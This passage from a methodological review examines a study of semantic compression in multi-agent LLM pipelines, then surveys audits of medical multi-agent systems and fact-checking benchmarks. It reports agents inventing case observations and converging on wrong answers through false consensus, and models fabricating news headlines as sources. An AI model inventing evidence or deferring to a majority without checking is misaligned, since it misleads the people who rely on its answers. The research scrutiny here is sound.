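The paper also lacks confidence intervals. Each mean is based on only ten texts, so one or two unusual texts can shift it noticeably. Fernandez could get a rough estimate of the uncertainty by bootstrapping, without running the pipeline again. This involves drawing ten texts at random from each label's ten, allowing repeats, recalculating the compression, and doing this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Variation between runs of the models would add to that uncertainty. Either source of variation could easily eliminate a 1.2-point gap between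 political claims and triage notes.

The missing single-agent figures are the most serious omission, because without them we cannot tell whether the three-step pipeline labels items worse than one model working alone. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible even with hospital data. In that study, models predicted ESI levels for paediatric patients from the raw triage notes, from short summaries that a model had written, and from lists of symptoms and vital signs that a model had extracted. The study counted under-triage and over-triage separately for each type of input. If a model makes more errors from the summaries than from the notes, the summaries are the likely cause.

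Fernandez acknowledges several other limits. Many experiments use only 50 items per condition, the comparison of Evaluators relies on one main model, and the embedding score is only a proxy for differences in meaning. Fernandez thinks these limit how far the result generalises but don't cast doubt on whether the effect exists. That seems right for the separation score, which fell in every domain in both versions. But this doesn't show that decisions got worse, which the paper doesn't measure, or that the effect occurs outside these three domains.

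### Errors between agents in larger audits

Other researchers have studied the intermediate stages of multi-agent systems by reading the agents' output or having another model read it. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises, sorts 1,642 records of runs on seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. These come from the system's design, misalignment between agents, or poor checking of the result. Fernandez presents compression as another kind of failure, which shows up in the geometry of the texts even when each text reads well.

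*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed medical evidence. The researchers studied six systems that imitate a meeting of specialists. Agents with roles such as radiologist or internist give opinions, review each other's reasoning and agree on an answer. The cases were exam-style questions, some with medical images. The researchers first studied 720 logs and defined ten kinds of failure. They then had an auditing model look for these failures as the systems worked through 14,400 cases.

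Teams of agents were not reliably more accurate than a single model. Some combinations did better, but many did worse when the single model was already strong. The auditing model found an observation with no basis in the case material in 16.6% of cases, and in 98.4% it found agents repeating their first opinions when they should have gone back to the evidence. In one case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp. The other agents then wrongly assumed the case involved surgery, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer.

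Zhu and colleagues call this kind of agreement false consensus, meaning that the agents agree, but not because each has checked the evidence. The step that writes up the group's conclusion can make the problem worse. In 28.8% of cases, this step relied on an opinion because of the role attached to it, such as "radiologist", and in 5.1% it dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong majority. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the final summary attributed the conflict to terminology.

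These rates are estimates because the auditing model makes mistakes. To check it, three medical experts judged 400 cases, half of which the model had flagged. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found only six failures among the 200 cases it had not flagged. The true rates of some common failures are therefore probably lower than the reported ones.

The share of summaries that ignored a contradiction rose from 3.4% at the first round of synthesis to 69.8% at the third. This rise may reflect which cases lasted three rounds as much as any decline in reasoning caused by the extra rounds. The failure affected only 5.5% of all audited cases, so at most about 8% of audited cases can have reached a third synthesis, and those were probably the ones on which the agents disagreed most.

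An audit like this can catch errors that a compression score would miss. For example, an invented surgical clamp makes a text more distinctive, so it might even increase the text's distance from its neighbours. The audit also traces errors through to the final answer, which Fernandez's study does not do.

Good scores at each stage don't guarantee a good result either. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares 26 multi-agent systems with eight single agents. The multi-agent systems had higher diagnostic accuracy in 52.9% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant advantage. One system that combined the best-scoring component for each stage performed poorly. The researchers examined its errors on 1,190 test cases and traced the failure to a breakdown in information flow between stages. Likewise, a low compression score at the Evaluator would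 not guarantee that the Decider could use what it received.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* distinguishes between information that is still available to the next agent and information that still directs what the agent does. An assessment could mention a patient's chest pain, for instance, but no longer convey that the patient must be seen at once. Other information never reaches the next agent. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent leaves a note for its successor. When it took several agents to work out a rule, early observations that would have revealed it dropped out of the notes because no single writer knew that they mattered.

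Access to the original record was the most effective remedy. With notes still limited to 300 characters, agents that wrote from the full record instead of the previous note recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the settings where the loss was largest. An equivalent test of Fernandez's pipeline would give the Decider the original text along with the Evaluator's assessment. If the Decider's labels improved, the handover was omitting information it needed. If they stayed the same, the problem would more likely be the Decider's judgement or the reference labels.

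## Whether a measured loss is a loss of information

The fall in separation that Fernandez reports could mean that the Evaluator's text gives the Decider less information about the correct label. Separation could also fall without any such loss, because it is well above zero even when the labels are unrelated to the texts. If someone assigns five labels at random to 50 texts, ten texts per label, the mean embeddings of the five groups will still lie some distance apart because each group contains different texts.

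### How far apart meaningless labels lie

This chance distance depends on how many texts carry each label and how similar the texts are to one another. The derivation below and the comparisons with Fernandez's figures are this reference's own arithmetic, not the paper's.

Assume that every embedding has length 1, which is the default for the model Fernandez used. The similarity of two texts is then the dot product of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Let *s* be the average similarity between two different texts with the same label, *n* the number of texts per label, and *m* the mean of their embeddings. The squared length of *m* is the average of *n*² dot products. In *n* of these, a text is paired with itself and the product is 1. In the rest, the product averages *s*. So, on average,

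|*m*|² = [*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*s*] / *n*² = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

If the labels carry no signal, texts with different labels are just as similar as texts with the same label, so the dot product of two label means also averages *s*. The squared distance between two means is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂|² = 2[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*] − 2*s* = 2(1 − *s*)/*n*

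The root-mean-square distance is therefore √(2(1 − *s*)/*n*). The table compares values from this formula with the published figures. The assumed similarity is 0.1 for the inputs, which is plausible for short texts on varied subjects, and 0.65 for the Evaluator's texts, for which Fernandez reports 0.61 to 0.68.

| Quantity | Expected from meaningless labels | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Input separation, 10 texts per label | 0.42 | 0.4345, 0.4165 and 0.4433 (version 1) |
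| Evaluator separation, 10 texts per label | 0.26 | 0.2534 (version 1, claims) |
| Similarity between label means at the Evaluator, 10 texts per label | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.96 (version 1, claims) |
| Input separation, 100 texts per label | 0.13 | 0.1480 (version 2, claims) |

The three version 1 inputs have almost the same separation, although there is no obvious reason why degrees of truth, praise and medical urgency should be equally far apart. Chance would explain the similarity, because the chance distance depends mostly on the number of texts per label. If the texts had nothing in common (*s* = 0), the formula would give 0.447 for ten texts per label, which is more than any of the three separations.

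The formula also explains why Fernandez reports a higher similarity between labels (0.93 to 0.96) than within a label (0.61 to 0.68) at the Evaluator stage. Fernandez concludes that texts from different categories have become more alike than texts from the same category. But the higher figures are probably similarities between label means, since geometry limits the average similarity between individual texts with different labels to about 0.71 here. Averaging ten texts cancels out many of their individual differences, so the means of any two groups from the same set of texts are similar. The expected similarity between them is *s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*], or 0.95 when *s* is 0.65 and *n* is 10.

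If the separation were entirely due to chance, the number of texts would cancel out of the compression percentage:

compression = 1 − √[(1 − *s*(Evaluator)) / (1 − *s*(input))]

A rise in similarity from 0.1 to 0.65 gives a compression of 38%, close to the 41.7% in version 1. On this reading, the percentage measures how much more similar all the texts have become, regardless of their labels.

### What changed between the versions

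Version 2 gives an input separation of 0.1480 for political claims, about a third of the version 1 figure. With 10.3% compression, the Evaluator separation would be about 0.13, compared with 0.39 if the input separation had not changed from version 1. Fernandez attributes the revised results to the switch from Italian to English prompts. But the input is the original claim, before any agent has read it, so under the method Fernandez describes, no prompt can affect its embedding.

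A change from 10 to 100 texts per label could have this effect, and 500 balanced claims would provide 100 for each of five labels. The paper describes a sample of 50 claims and another of 500, but does not make clear which produced the 0.1480. In version 2's series of 20 prompts, which used English prompts and 50 claims, the separation is still about 0.43 at the mildest settings. The 0.1480 was also measured in English, which suggests that the difference comes from the number of claims.

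The other two domains fit this explanation. The film reviews had English prompts in both versions, yet their input separation fell from 0.4165 to 0.2077. The triage prompts changed language, but their input separation stayed at 0.4433. The prompt language may still have affected the Evaluator's texts, which would help explain why compression fell for claims and triage notes but hardly changed for reviews.

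If version 1 used ten claims per label and version 2 a hundred, the two figures together give a rough estimate of the real signal. When the labels carry information, the expected squared distance is *D*² + 2(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of texts per label, *s* is their similarity, and *D* is the distance that would remain with unlimited texts. Solving for both versions gives an *s* of about 0.07 and a *D* of about 0.06. Nearly all of the original 0.4345 would then be due to chance.

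This doesn't prove that the separation is only noise, because Fernandez doesn't report how similar the input texts are and the sample sizes are a guess. A shuffle test would settle the matter by keeping the texts and embeddings fixed, reassigning the labels at random with the same number per label, and recalculating the separation. Repeating this a thousand times would give the range of separations that meaningless labels produce. If the real separation fell within that range, the embeddings would provide no evidence of a difference between labels. If it were clearly higher, the excess would be the signal, and Fernandez could compare its size at the input and at the Evaluator.

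The test needs no new calls to a language model, because Fernandez saved the text from every stage. The bootstrap described in the previous section can't replace the test because it keeps the real labels. It shows how much the separation varies, but not how large the separation would be if the labels were meaningless.

### What a rewrite can add or remove

Even if the labels passed the shuffle test at the input and the signal then shrank at the Evaluator, the text might not have lost anything useful. Suppose the Evaluator copied each claim word for word and added the same three paragraphs on how to check facts. The embeddings would move closer together, but the Decider could still read every claim in full. Conversely, changing "crushing chest pain" to "mild chest pain" might hardly move an embedding but could change the correct triage level.

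Information theory has a stricter definition of loss. The mutual information between a text and its label is the average amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the label. With five equally common labels, the uncertainty before reading is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a text narrows the options to two equally likely labels, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the text has supplied 1.32 bits.

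The data-processing inequality limits what a rewrite can do to this quantity. Let *Y* be the label, *X* the original text, and *Z* a text that the pipeline produces from *X* alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this to messages between agents. They give a simple proof that the lowest error rate achievable with the original is never higher than the lowest achievable with the message, because anyone who has the original can produce the message from it and then make whatever decision the recipient would have made.

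This holds only for a reader who makes the best possible use of the text. Tran and Kiela point out that real models may use long or noisy inputs badly, in which case a well-made message can help. They gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates) to answer questions that need several facts. With 500 tokens, one DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of one question set correctly when working alone and 33.2% when working as a chain of agents. On another set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a chain. Single agents generally did at least as well as teams except at the smallest budget, but the inequality does not guarantee this for real models.

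Encryption shows most clearly how processing can make information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers an encrypted message that a reader with unlimited computing power could decode. The encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, but a person or an ordinary program can predict the label far better from the plain version. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a particular set of predictors, as the improvement in the best prediction available from that set when the predictor can see the text. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

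What a language model learned in training can have the same effect as decoding. Take the claim "Our city has lost half its police officers since 2019." If the Evaluator learned the real staffing figures, it may write that the force shrank by a tenth. A Decider without those figures could judge little from the claim alone, but now has good reason to choose "false". The inequality still holds because it assumes an ideal reader who already knows everything about how claims relate to verdicts. No real Decider has that knowledge, so in practice the Evaluator has added information about the label.

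A search tool brings in evidence that was not in the original text, so the inequality no longer applies to the text alone. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools as one way multi-agent systems can get around the limit.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split a system's error rate into the lowest rate that the available information allows and the extra error from using that information badly. Suppose the Evaluator describes many patients as having "chest discomfort with accompanying symptoms", and 60% of them belong at ESI 3 and 40% at ESI 2. The best possible Decider that sees only this phrase will choose ESI 3 every time and misclassify 40% of these patients. If the actual Decider misclassifies 50%, the other ten points come from poor use of the text. A better Decider could remove those ten points, but the 40% can fall only if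 the Decider gets more information, for instance from the original notes.

### Testing whether the label is still recoverable

Fernandez suggests training a simple classifier to predict the reference label from the embeddings at each stage, which is a more direct test than separation. The classifier learns from some items and is tested on others. If it does well on the Collector's texts and badly on the Evaluator's, the Evaluator has probably removed or obscured useful information. If it does equally well on both, the label is just as recoverable as before, even if the means have moved closer together.

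Each stage needs its own classifier, since one trained on original claims might fail on the assessments only because the style is unfamiliar. The test also needs more than 50 items. With five balanced labels, random guessing averages 20% accuracy, but it could score anywhere from about 9% to 31% on 50 items, compared with about 16% to 24% on 500.

A good result shows that the label is still recoverable, but a bad one is harder to interpret. Embeddings discard much of the detail in a text, so a small classifier may miss a sign of urgency that the Decider would detect. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the test measures the information that classifier can use. The classifier may do badly even on LIAR's original claims, because they come without evidence.

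Another approach measures, without labels, how much of the original text survives. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems in which a small model summarises a document for a larger one. It compares the probability of a summary given its own document with its average probability given each of *N* documents. A summary that fits only its own document has retained a lot of information about it. The estimate can't exceed log *N*, or about 5.6 bits for 50 documents, so with few documents it may fail to distinguish a good summary from an excellent one.

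He and colleagues found that the amount of information per token correlated strongly with how well the larger model performed. This makes the measure useful for comparing summarisers in general, but it reflects information about the document, not the label. A triage summary could include a patient's age, job and travel plans, which would clearly identify the note it came from, but leave out the pallor and sweating that make the case urgent. Summaries can also mislead by stating something wrong, and 36.3% of the summariser errors that He and colleagues classified were summaries that contained a wrong answer.

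The Decider is the most relevant reader, and the previous section suggested giving it the original text to test what it has lost. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on mathematics problems in *The Decomposition Tax*. They built pipelines of three or four steps and ran each problem twice with the same model and instructions. In one run, each later step received only the output of the step before it. In the other, every step also received the original problem. The difference in accuracy between the two runs measures how much accuracy is lost in the handovers.

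Withholding the original problem sometimes lowered accuracy by a large amount. On one set of 200 problems, a pipeline using gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%. Restoring the problem therefore closed 40.5 points of the 64.5-point gap between the pipeline and the single call, or about 63%. The other 24 points must have come from something else in the pipeline's design.

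Adding the problem back also makes the prompt longer, which might help for unrelated reasons. To check this, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks but kept the layout. This recovered none of the loss on the three models they tested.

The experiment also shows where information was lost. When the instruction for a step was to list the quantities in a problem, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points. Adding an instruction to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss to 7.0 points, and the same clause reduced the loss for all nine models tested on that set of problems. This is better evidence for specific instructions than Fernandez's compression scores because it concerns correct answers, although arithmetic problems are very different from triage notes.

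Bu and colleagues also found that, in pipelines with one step that condensed the text, restoring the original problem after that step helped more than restoring it before, on all seven models. In Fernandez's pipeline, the equivalent repair would be to show the original text to the Decider rather than the Evaluator.

A drop in accuracy is still not always a loss of information. A Decider that rated every patient exactly one level too urgent, on a scale extended to leave room for this, would have an accuracy of zero. But its answers would contain all the information needed to find the correct level, and anyone who noticed the pattern could fix it by making each rating one level less urgent. A confusion matrix would show this pattern. If the answers were instead scattered across the matrix, no relabelling could correct them.

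Mean absolute error is worth comparing too, because withholding the original text could make the errors larger without making them more frequent.

### When a warning counts as a failure

Even when a study measures outcomes instead of embeddings, readers still need to check what the score counts. In the pipeline Rahman (2026) studied in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, an apparent collapse may come largely from how success was defined.

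Rahman took 60 cases based on a US database of consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case had four versions of its evidence: one clean, one condensed so that details could disappear, one missing required items, and one containing noise and contradictions. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three stages. It made a decision, audited that decision for problems with the evidence, and then, in a stage called escalation, was supposed to deal with any problems. Of the 720 planned calls, 713 produced usable records.

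Rahman scored each output's format and success separately. An output had a valid format if software could read it and find all the required fields. To count as a success, it also needed a positive value in the "validity_judgment" field, which the model itself filled in.

| Stage | Valid format, clean evidence | Valid format, degraded evidence | Success, clean evidence | Success, degraded evidence |
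|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 51% | 58% to 85% | 51% | 0% |
| Audit | 52% | 68% to 88% | 52% | 0% |
| Escalation | 42% | 53% to 72% | 42% | 0% |

Outputs tended to be validly formatted more often when the evidence got worse, although for missing items the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Success fell to zero at every stage for every kind of damage. Rahman concludes that checking only the format can make a pipeline appear to improve while its performance on the evidence deteriorates.

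The format result is a useful warning that an output can have a valid format without being well founded. The success figures are much weaker evidence. Every output with a valid format counted as a success on clean evidence, and none did on degraded evidence. The fall in success at each stage therefore equals the share of outputs on clean evidence that had a valid format. At the audit stage, success fell by 52 points because 52% of those outputs had a valid format. If all of them had, the same rule would have produced a fall of 100 points.

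The problem with the rule is that it counts an audit output as a failure even when the auditor does its job and detects bad evidence. Among readable outputs, the audit flagged degraded evidence in all 48 condensed cases, all 41 with missing items and all 52 with contradictions. All 141 count as failures, though only six also carried a marker for false assurance.

Rahman doesn't publish the prompts, so the exact question behind "validity_judgment" is unknown. If the model was asked whether the evidence or the earlier decision was valid, then "no" was the right answer for damaged evidence, and the rule counted correct warnings as failures. The results fit this reading well. Rahman acknowledges that the rule may not separate inadequate evidence from effects of the prompt or output format, and that no independent person checked the model's judgements.

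The perfect detection rate also needs checking, because it covers only degraded evidence and an auditor that flagged everything would get the same score. The share of clean cases that the auditor flagged would show whether it could distinguish clean evidence from degraded evidence.

None of the escalation stage's 112 readable outputs on degraded evidence counted as a recovery. But even an ideal model can't reliably restore a detail that the pipeline has removed and the escalation stage can't look up. The sensible response in that case is to ask for the missing document or pass the case to a person. Rahman did not measure the quality of such referrals, and notes that a design with retrieval or human review might have produced recoveries.

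A fairer rule would define the right response for each kind of evidence before the experiment began. The pipeline should reach the correct decision when the evidence is clean and report what is missing when an essential item is absent. Graders who didn't know which version the model had received could then score the outputs. The same applies to triage, where the best response to a note without vital signs may be a request to measure them, but a score based only on ESI levels would count that request as an error.

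## Fact-checking systems tested against professional verdicts

Most tests of automated fact-checking compare a system's verdict with one that a professional fact-checker has already published. Researchers give the system a claim, ask for a label, and count how often the two verdicts match. They usually repeat the test under several conditions, in which the system sees only the claim, can search the web, or receives evidence from the researchers. The claims and reference labels stay the same, so a difference in scores shows how much the search or the evidence contributed. These tests measure the final answer, unlike Fernandez's separation score.

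### Fifteen models on 18 years of PolitiFact claims

For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. They compared 15 models on 6,137 claims spread across that period. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and all were released in 2024 or early 2025. The prompt gave the claim, the person or site that made it, and definitions of PolitiFact's six verdicts. Models could also answer "not enough information".

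The main score is macro F1. For each verdict, precision is how often PolitiFact gave that verdict when the model did, and recall is how often the model gave it when PolitiFact did. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the six verdicts' F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

The table shows accuracy, with macro F1 in brackets, for seven of the models. The last column gives results when the prompt also contained six summaries of PolitiFact articles. The third-column results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from separate search versions of those models.

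| Model | Claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% (0.14) | – | 41% (0.38) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% (0.25) | – | 85% (0.89) |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% (0.23) | 61% (0.57) | 86% (0.89) |
| GPT-4o | 27% (0.26) | 77% (0.76) | 86% (0.90) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% (0.31) | – | 85% (0.89) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% (0.32) | 29% (0.27) | 84% (0.88) |
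| o1 (reasoning) | 42% (0.38) | – | 87% (0.91) |

The models did badly when given only the claim. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims false, so a program that always answered "false" would be 31% accurate. Of the models in the table, only o1 clearly beat that. Some of the models' errors may be "not enough information" answers, which never match a PolitiFact verdict. The models compare better with the always-false program on macro F1, where it would score only 0.08.

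These results partly make up for the missing single-model figures in Fernandez's study. DeVerna and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, the model family Fernandez used. However, GPT-4o's 27% shows that a model can do badly on PolitiFact claims even without an Evaluator. A single model can also heavily favour one label. Llama 3.2 3B's published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 70% of the claims "mostly false".

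Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were only slightly better than standard ones. Web search helped the two OpenAI models a great deal but slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may have made little use of the search tool.

### Looking up the verdict

The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. That percentage is large partly because the starting scores were low. Llama 3.2 11B improved by as much as 351% but reached only 0.66, while the search version of GPT-4o improved by 21% and reached 0.92.

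A bigger problem is that the summaries contained the answers. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, then added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of each summary. For each test claim, a search program picked the six most similar summaries. In 98% of cases, these included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim, so the model could answer correctly by finding it and copying the verdict.

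DeVerna and colleagues' experiment shows that most of the models can recognise which of six summaries concerns the claim and report its verdict. They conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, and that leading models can work out the correct label when they have it. The experiment doesn't establish the second conclusion, because a model could simply copy the label from the summary. To test judgement more fairly, researchers could remove the verdicts, and any sentence that states the conclusion, from the summaries. They could also attach wrong verdicts to some summaries and check whether a model copies them or sometimes disagrees after weighing the evidence.

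Looking up verdicts is still useful, because politicians repeat themselves and a newsroom may want to know whether someone has already checked a claim. But the test claims were worded exactly as in PolitiFact's archive, and politicians often rephrase a claim when they repeat it. The models also often gave a verdict when the matching summary was absent, instead of answering "not enough information". A newly made claim has no matching summary, so this weakness would matter most on the claims that a newsroom most needs to check.

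The search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, or 72% of the answers that contained any link. Its 77% accuracy therefore reflects some mixture of researching the claims and looking up PolitiFact's verdicts. Blocking PolitiFact's site would help separate the two, although other fact-checkers and news outlets often report the same verdicts.

### Six verdicts or two

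Scores also depend heavily on the number of labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate when it sorted PolitiFact claims into true and false. When it used all six PolitiFact labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on true claims to 47% on mostly-true ones.

A score of 70% on two labels is only 10 percentage points better than always answering "false" would achieve, because 60% of the claims DeVerna and colleagues tested are false if "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire" all count as false. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 papers on fact-checking with language models, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn that standard scores can mislead when labels are unevenly distributed.

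Merging labels removes some errors that hardly matter. Even with both web search and summaries, GPT-4o missed 36% of the pants-on-fire claims, but it appears to have called most of those "false". But merging also counts a one-step disagreement between "half true" and "mostly false" as a complete error, although the boundary between them is a matter of judgement, and it no longer counts a two-step error between "pants on fire" and "mostly false". Reporting the full confusion matrix lets readers merge the labels themselves.

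### Which sources the models trust

A fact-checker also has to decide which sources to believe. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the outlets it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini classified a third of these as unreliable.

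All three models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. NewsGuard's ratings are also judgements, but they can't easily explain this pattern, because NewsGuard had rated all these outlets reliable.

The models' outputs may have depended more on outlets' reputations than on the content of their homepages. When Loru and colleagues supplied only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. If the models learned these reputations from their training data, they may also have learned any political slant in them.

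Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, tested how models choose their own sources. They took 12 political statements, told three models whether each was true, and asked for supporting headlines from ten named news outlets. They ran each statement 160 times, which produced 1,920 responses per model. They then searched a news database for the headlines.

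A database search found no similar match for 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines from GPT-4o mini, or for 1,795 of the 1,805 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually left out the headline or the outlet, which is arguably better for a model that can't look anything up. The search returned only ten results per headline, so it may have missed some real articles, but it is unlikely to have missed thousands.

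GPT-4o mini and Claude also cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN far more often than right-leaning outlets. The 1,920 responses covered only 12 statements, with 160 responses to each, so they show what the models tend to cite for those statements but are weak evidence of what they would cite for others. DeVerna and colleagues found a similar lean across thousands of claims. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly cited highly rated sites with left-leaning audiences, and the lean remained when the researchers left out PolitiFact.

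None of this shows that the verdicts are biased, because Proma and colleagues supplied the verdicts themselves, and Loru and colleagues asked about outlets, not claims. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare error rates on claims by politicians of different parties and check whether the errors tend to favour one side.

### From science to the web to climate posts

All the verdicts in the PolitiFact study came from one organisation. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on four datasets to see whether good results carry over. AVeriTeC contains claims from fact-checking websites, with evidence from the web. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts and ClimateCheck has climate claims from social media, both with evidence from scientific abstracts. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia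 passages. The labels show whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and two of the datasets add a label for conflicting evidence.

The table shows macro F1 for six of the systems. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the top two entries in a 2025 contest based on AVeriTeC. The word-count classifier is a simple statistical program that uses only the words of the claim.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
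|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved evidence | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

SANCTUARY was the best of these systems on three datasets, but on ClimateCheck it did worse than random guessing and far worse than the word-count classifier. Its SciFact score alone would not have predicted this result.

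The size of the fall is uncertain. SANCTUARY's per-label F1 scores on ClimateCheck average 0.51, but the paper reports a macro F1 of 0.31. Macro F1 is the average of the per-label scores, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same results. If 0.51 is correct, SANCTUARY's score fell by 0.19 from SciFact to ClimateCheck instead of 0.39, and it beat random guessing by a wide margin but still lost to the classifier. The discrepancy matters even more for Llama 70B, whose per-label scores average 0.50 with retrieved evidence. If those scores are correct, the evidence helped.

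The comparison with the classifier is also uneven, because Usmanova and colleagues trained it separately on examples from each dataset, while SANCTUARY and AIC CTU had no training on the climate datasets. The result shows that a simple program trained on the kind of claim it is tested on can beat a sophisticated one built for another kind, but not that the simple program transfers better, since nobody trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Its success on ClimateCheck also suggests that the labels in that dataset can often be predicted from the wording of the claim alone.

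The choice of score can change how systems rank on AVeriTeC. AIC CTU leads SANCTUARY by 0.536 to 0.220 on the contest's official measure, which takes account of the evidence a system finds, but SANCTUARY leads by 71% to 61% on the accuracy of its verdicts.

Usmanova and colleagues blame most of the errors on retrieval, the step that finds evidence. When they replaced the retrieved documents with evidence chosen by human annotators, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. They then tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two small samples. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

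| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 correct | 38 correct |
| Retrieved by word matching | 24 correct | 33 correct |
| Chosen by human annotators | 55 correct | 39 correct |

Retrieved evidence lowered the model's score substantially on AVeriTeC, and letting the model request a second round of searching only raised that score from 24 to 30. But even with the annotators' evidence, the model got only four more answers right than with no evidence, and on ClimateCheck only one more. Better retrieval would prevent the drop in score, but these samples give little sign that it would make the model do much better than it does with the claim alone.

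The instructions may also have caused part of the damage. The prompt for the Llama models told them to answer "not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient. If Claude had a similar prompt and received irrelevant documents, that answer would have followed the instructions but been scored as wrong whenever the reference label was "refuted". Rahman's audit results had the same flaw. A breakdown of Claude's wrong answers would show how many were of this kind.

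Label errors add more uncertainty. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors, and both models attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable reference labels. The researchers therefore advise readers to ignore differences of less than about five points. This threshold is a rough guide, because the reviewers were language models and agreed only moderately.

### Old verdicts and new claims

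Claude judged 51 of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly without any evidence, but it is unclear how. The claims come from fact-checking websites and the dataset has been public since 2023, so the model may have learned the published verdicts in training. It may also have known enough about the world to judge the claims, or the wording of some claims may have hinted at the verdict. The difference matters because only general knowledge would help much with new claims.

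A model may be unable to recall verdicts even if they were in its training data. PolitiFact's articles had been online for years when DeVerna and colleagues ran their tests, yet most of the models they tested without search or summaries matched fewer than a third of the verdicts. Newer models may recall more.

The cleanest solution is to test models on claims made after their training ended. If the models can search the web, researchers also have to exclude pages published after the claim, or the search will return the fact-checker's verdict. They also have to repeat the test with fresh claims for each new model. DeVerna and colleagues did not run such a test, and they warn that performance on breaking news may be worse.

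Dates also matter because the truth of a claim can change. One false statement used by Proma and colleagues was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on US roads. It was false in 2024 but may one day be true. A PolitiFact verdict applies to the time when someone made the claim, but DeVerna and colleagues' prompt didn't include the date. A claim that unemployment has fallen since last year could be true in one year and false in another, and a model given only the sentence and the speaker may not have enough information to tell which year applies. Missing dates may explain some of the errors in the claim-only condition. They may also explain part of the gain from search and summaries, since a PolitiFact article usually makes clear when the claim was made. Adding the date to every prompt would be an easy way to check.

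### Medical texts and false alarms

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to use unpublished texts. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built a test of 2,116 short texts from a Chinese company's internal medical encyclopedia and its consultation platforms. Half are correct and half contain one factual error. One erroneous text lists "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms of varicose veins. Medical professionals labelled the texts, and the models had to classify each one as correct or incorrect.

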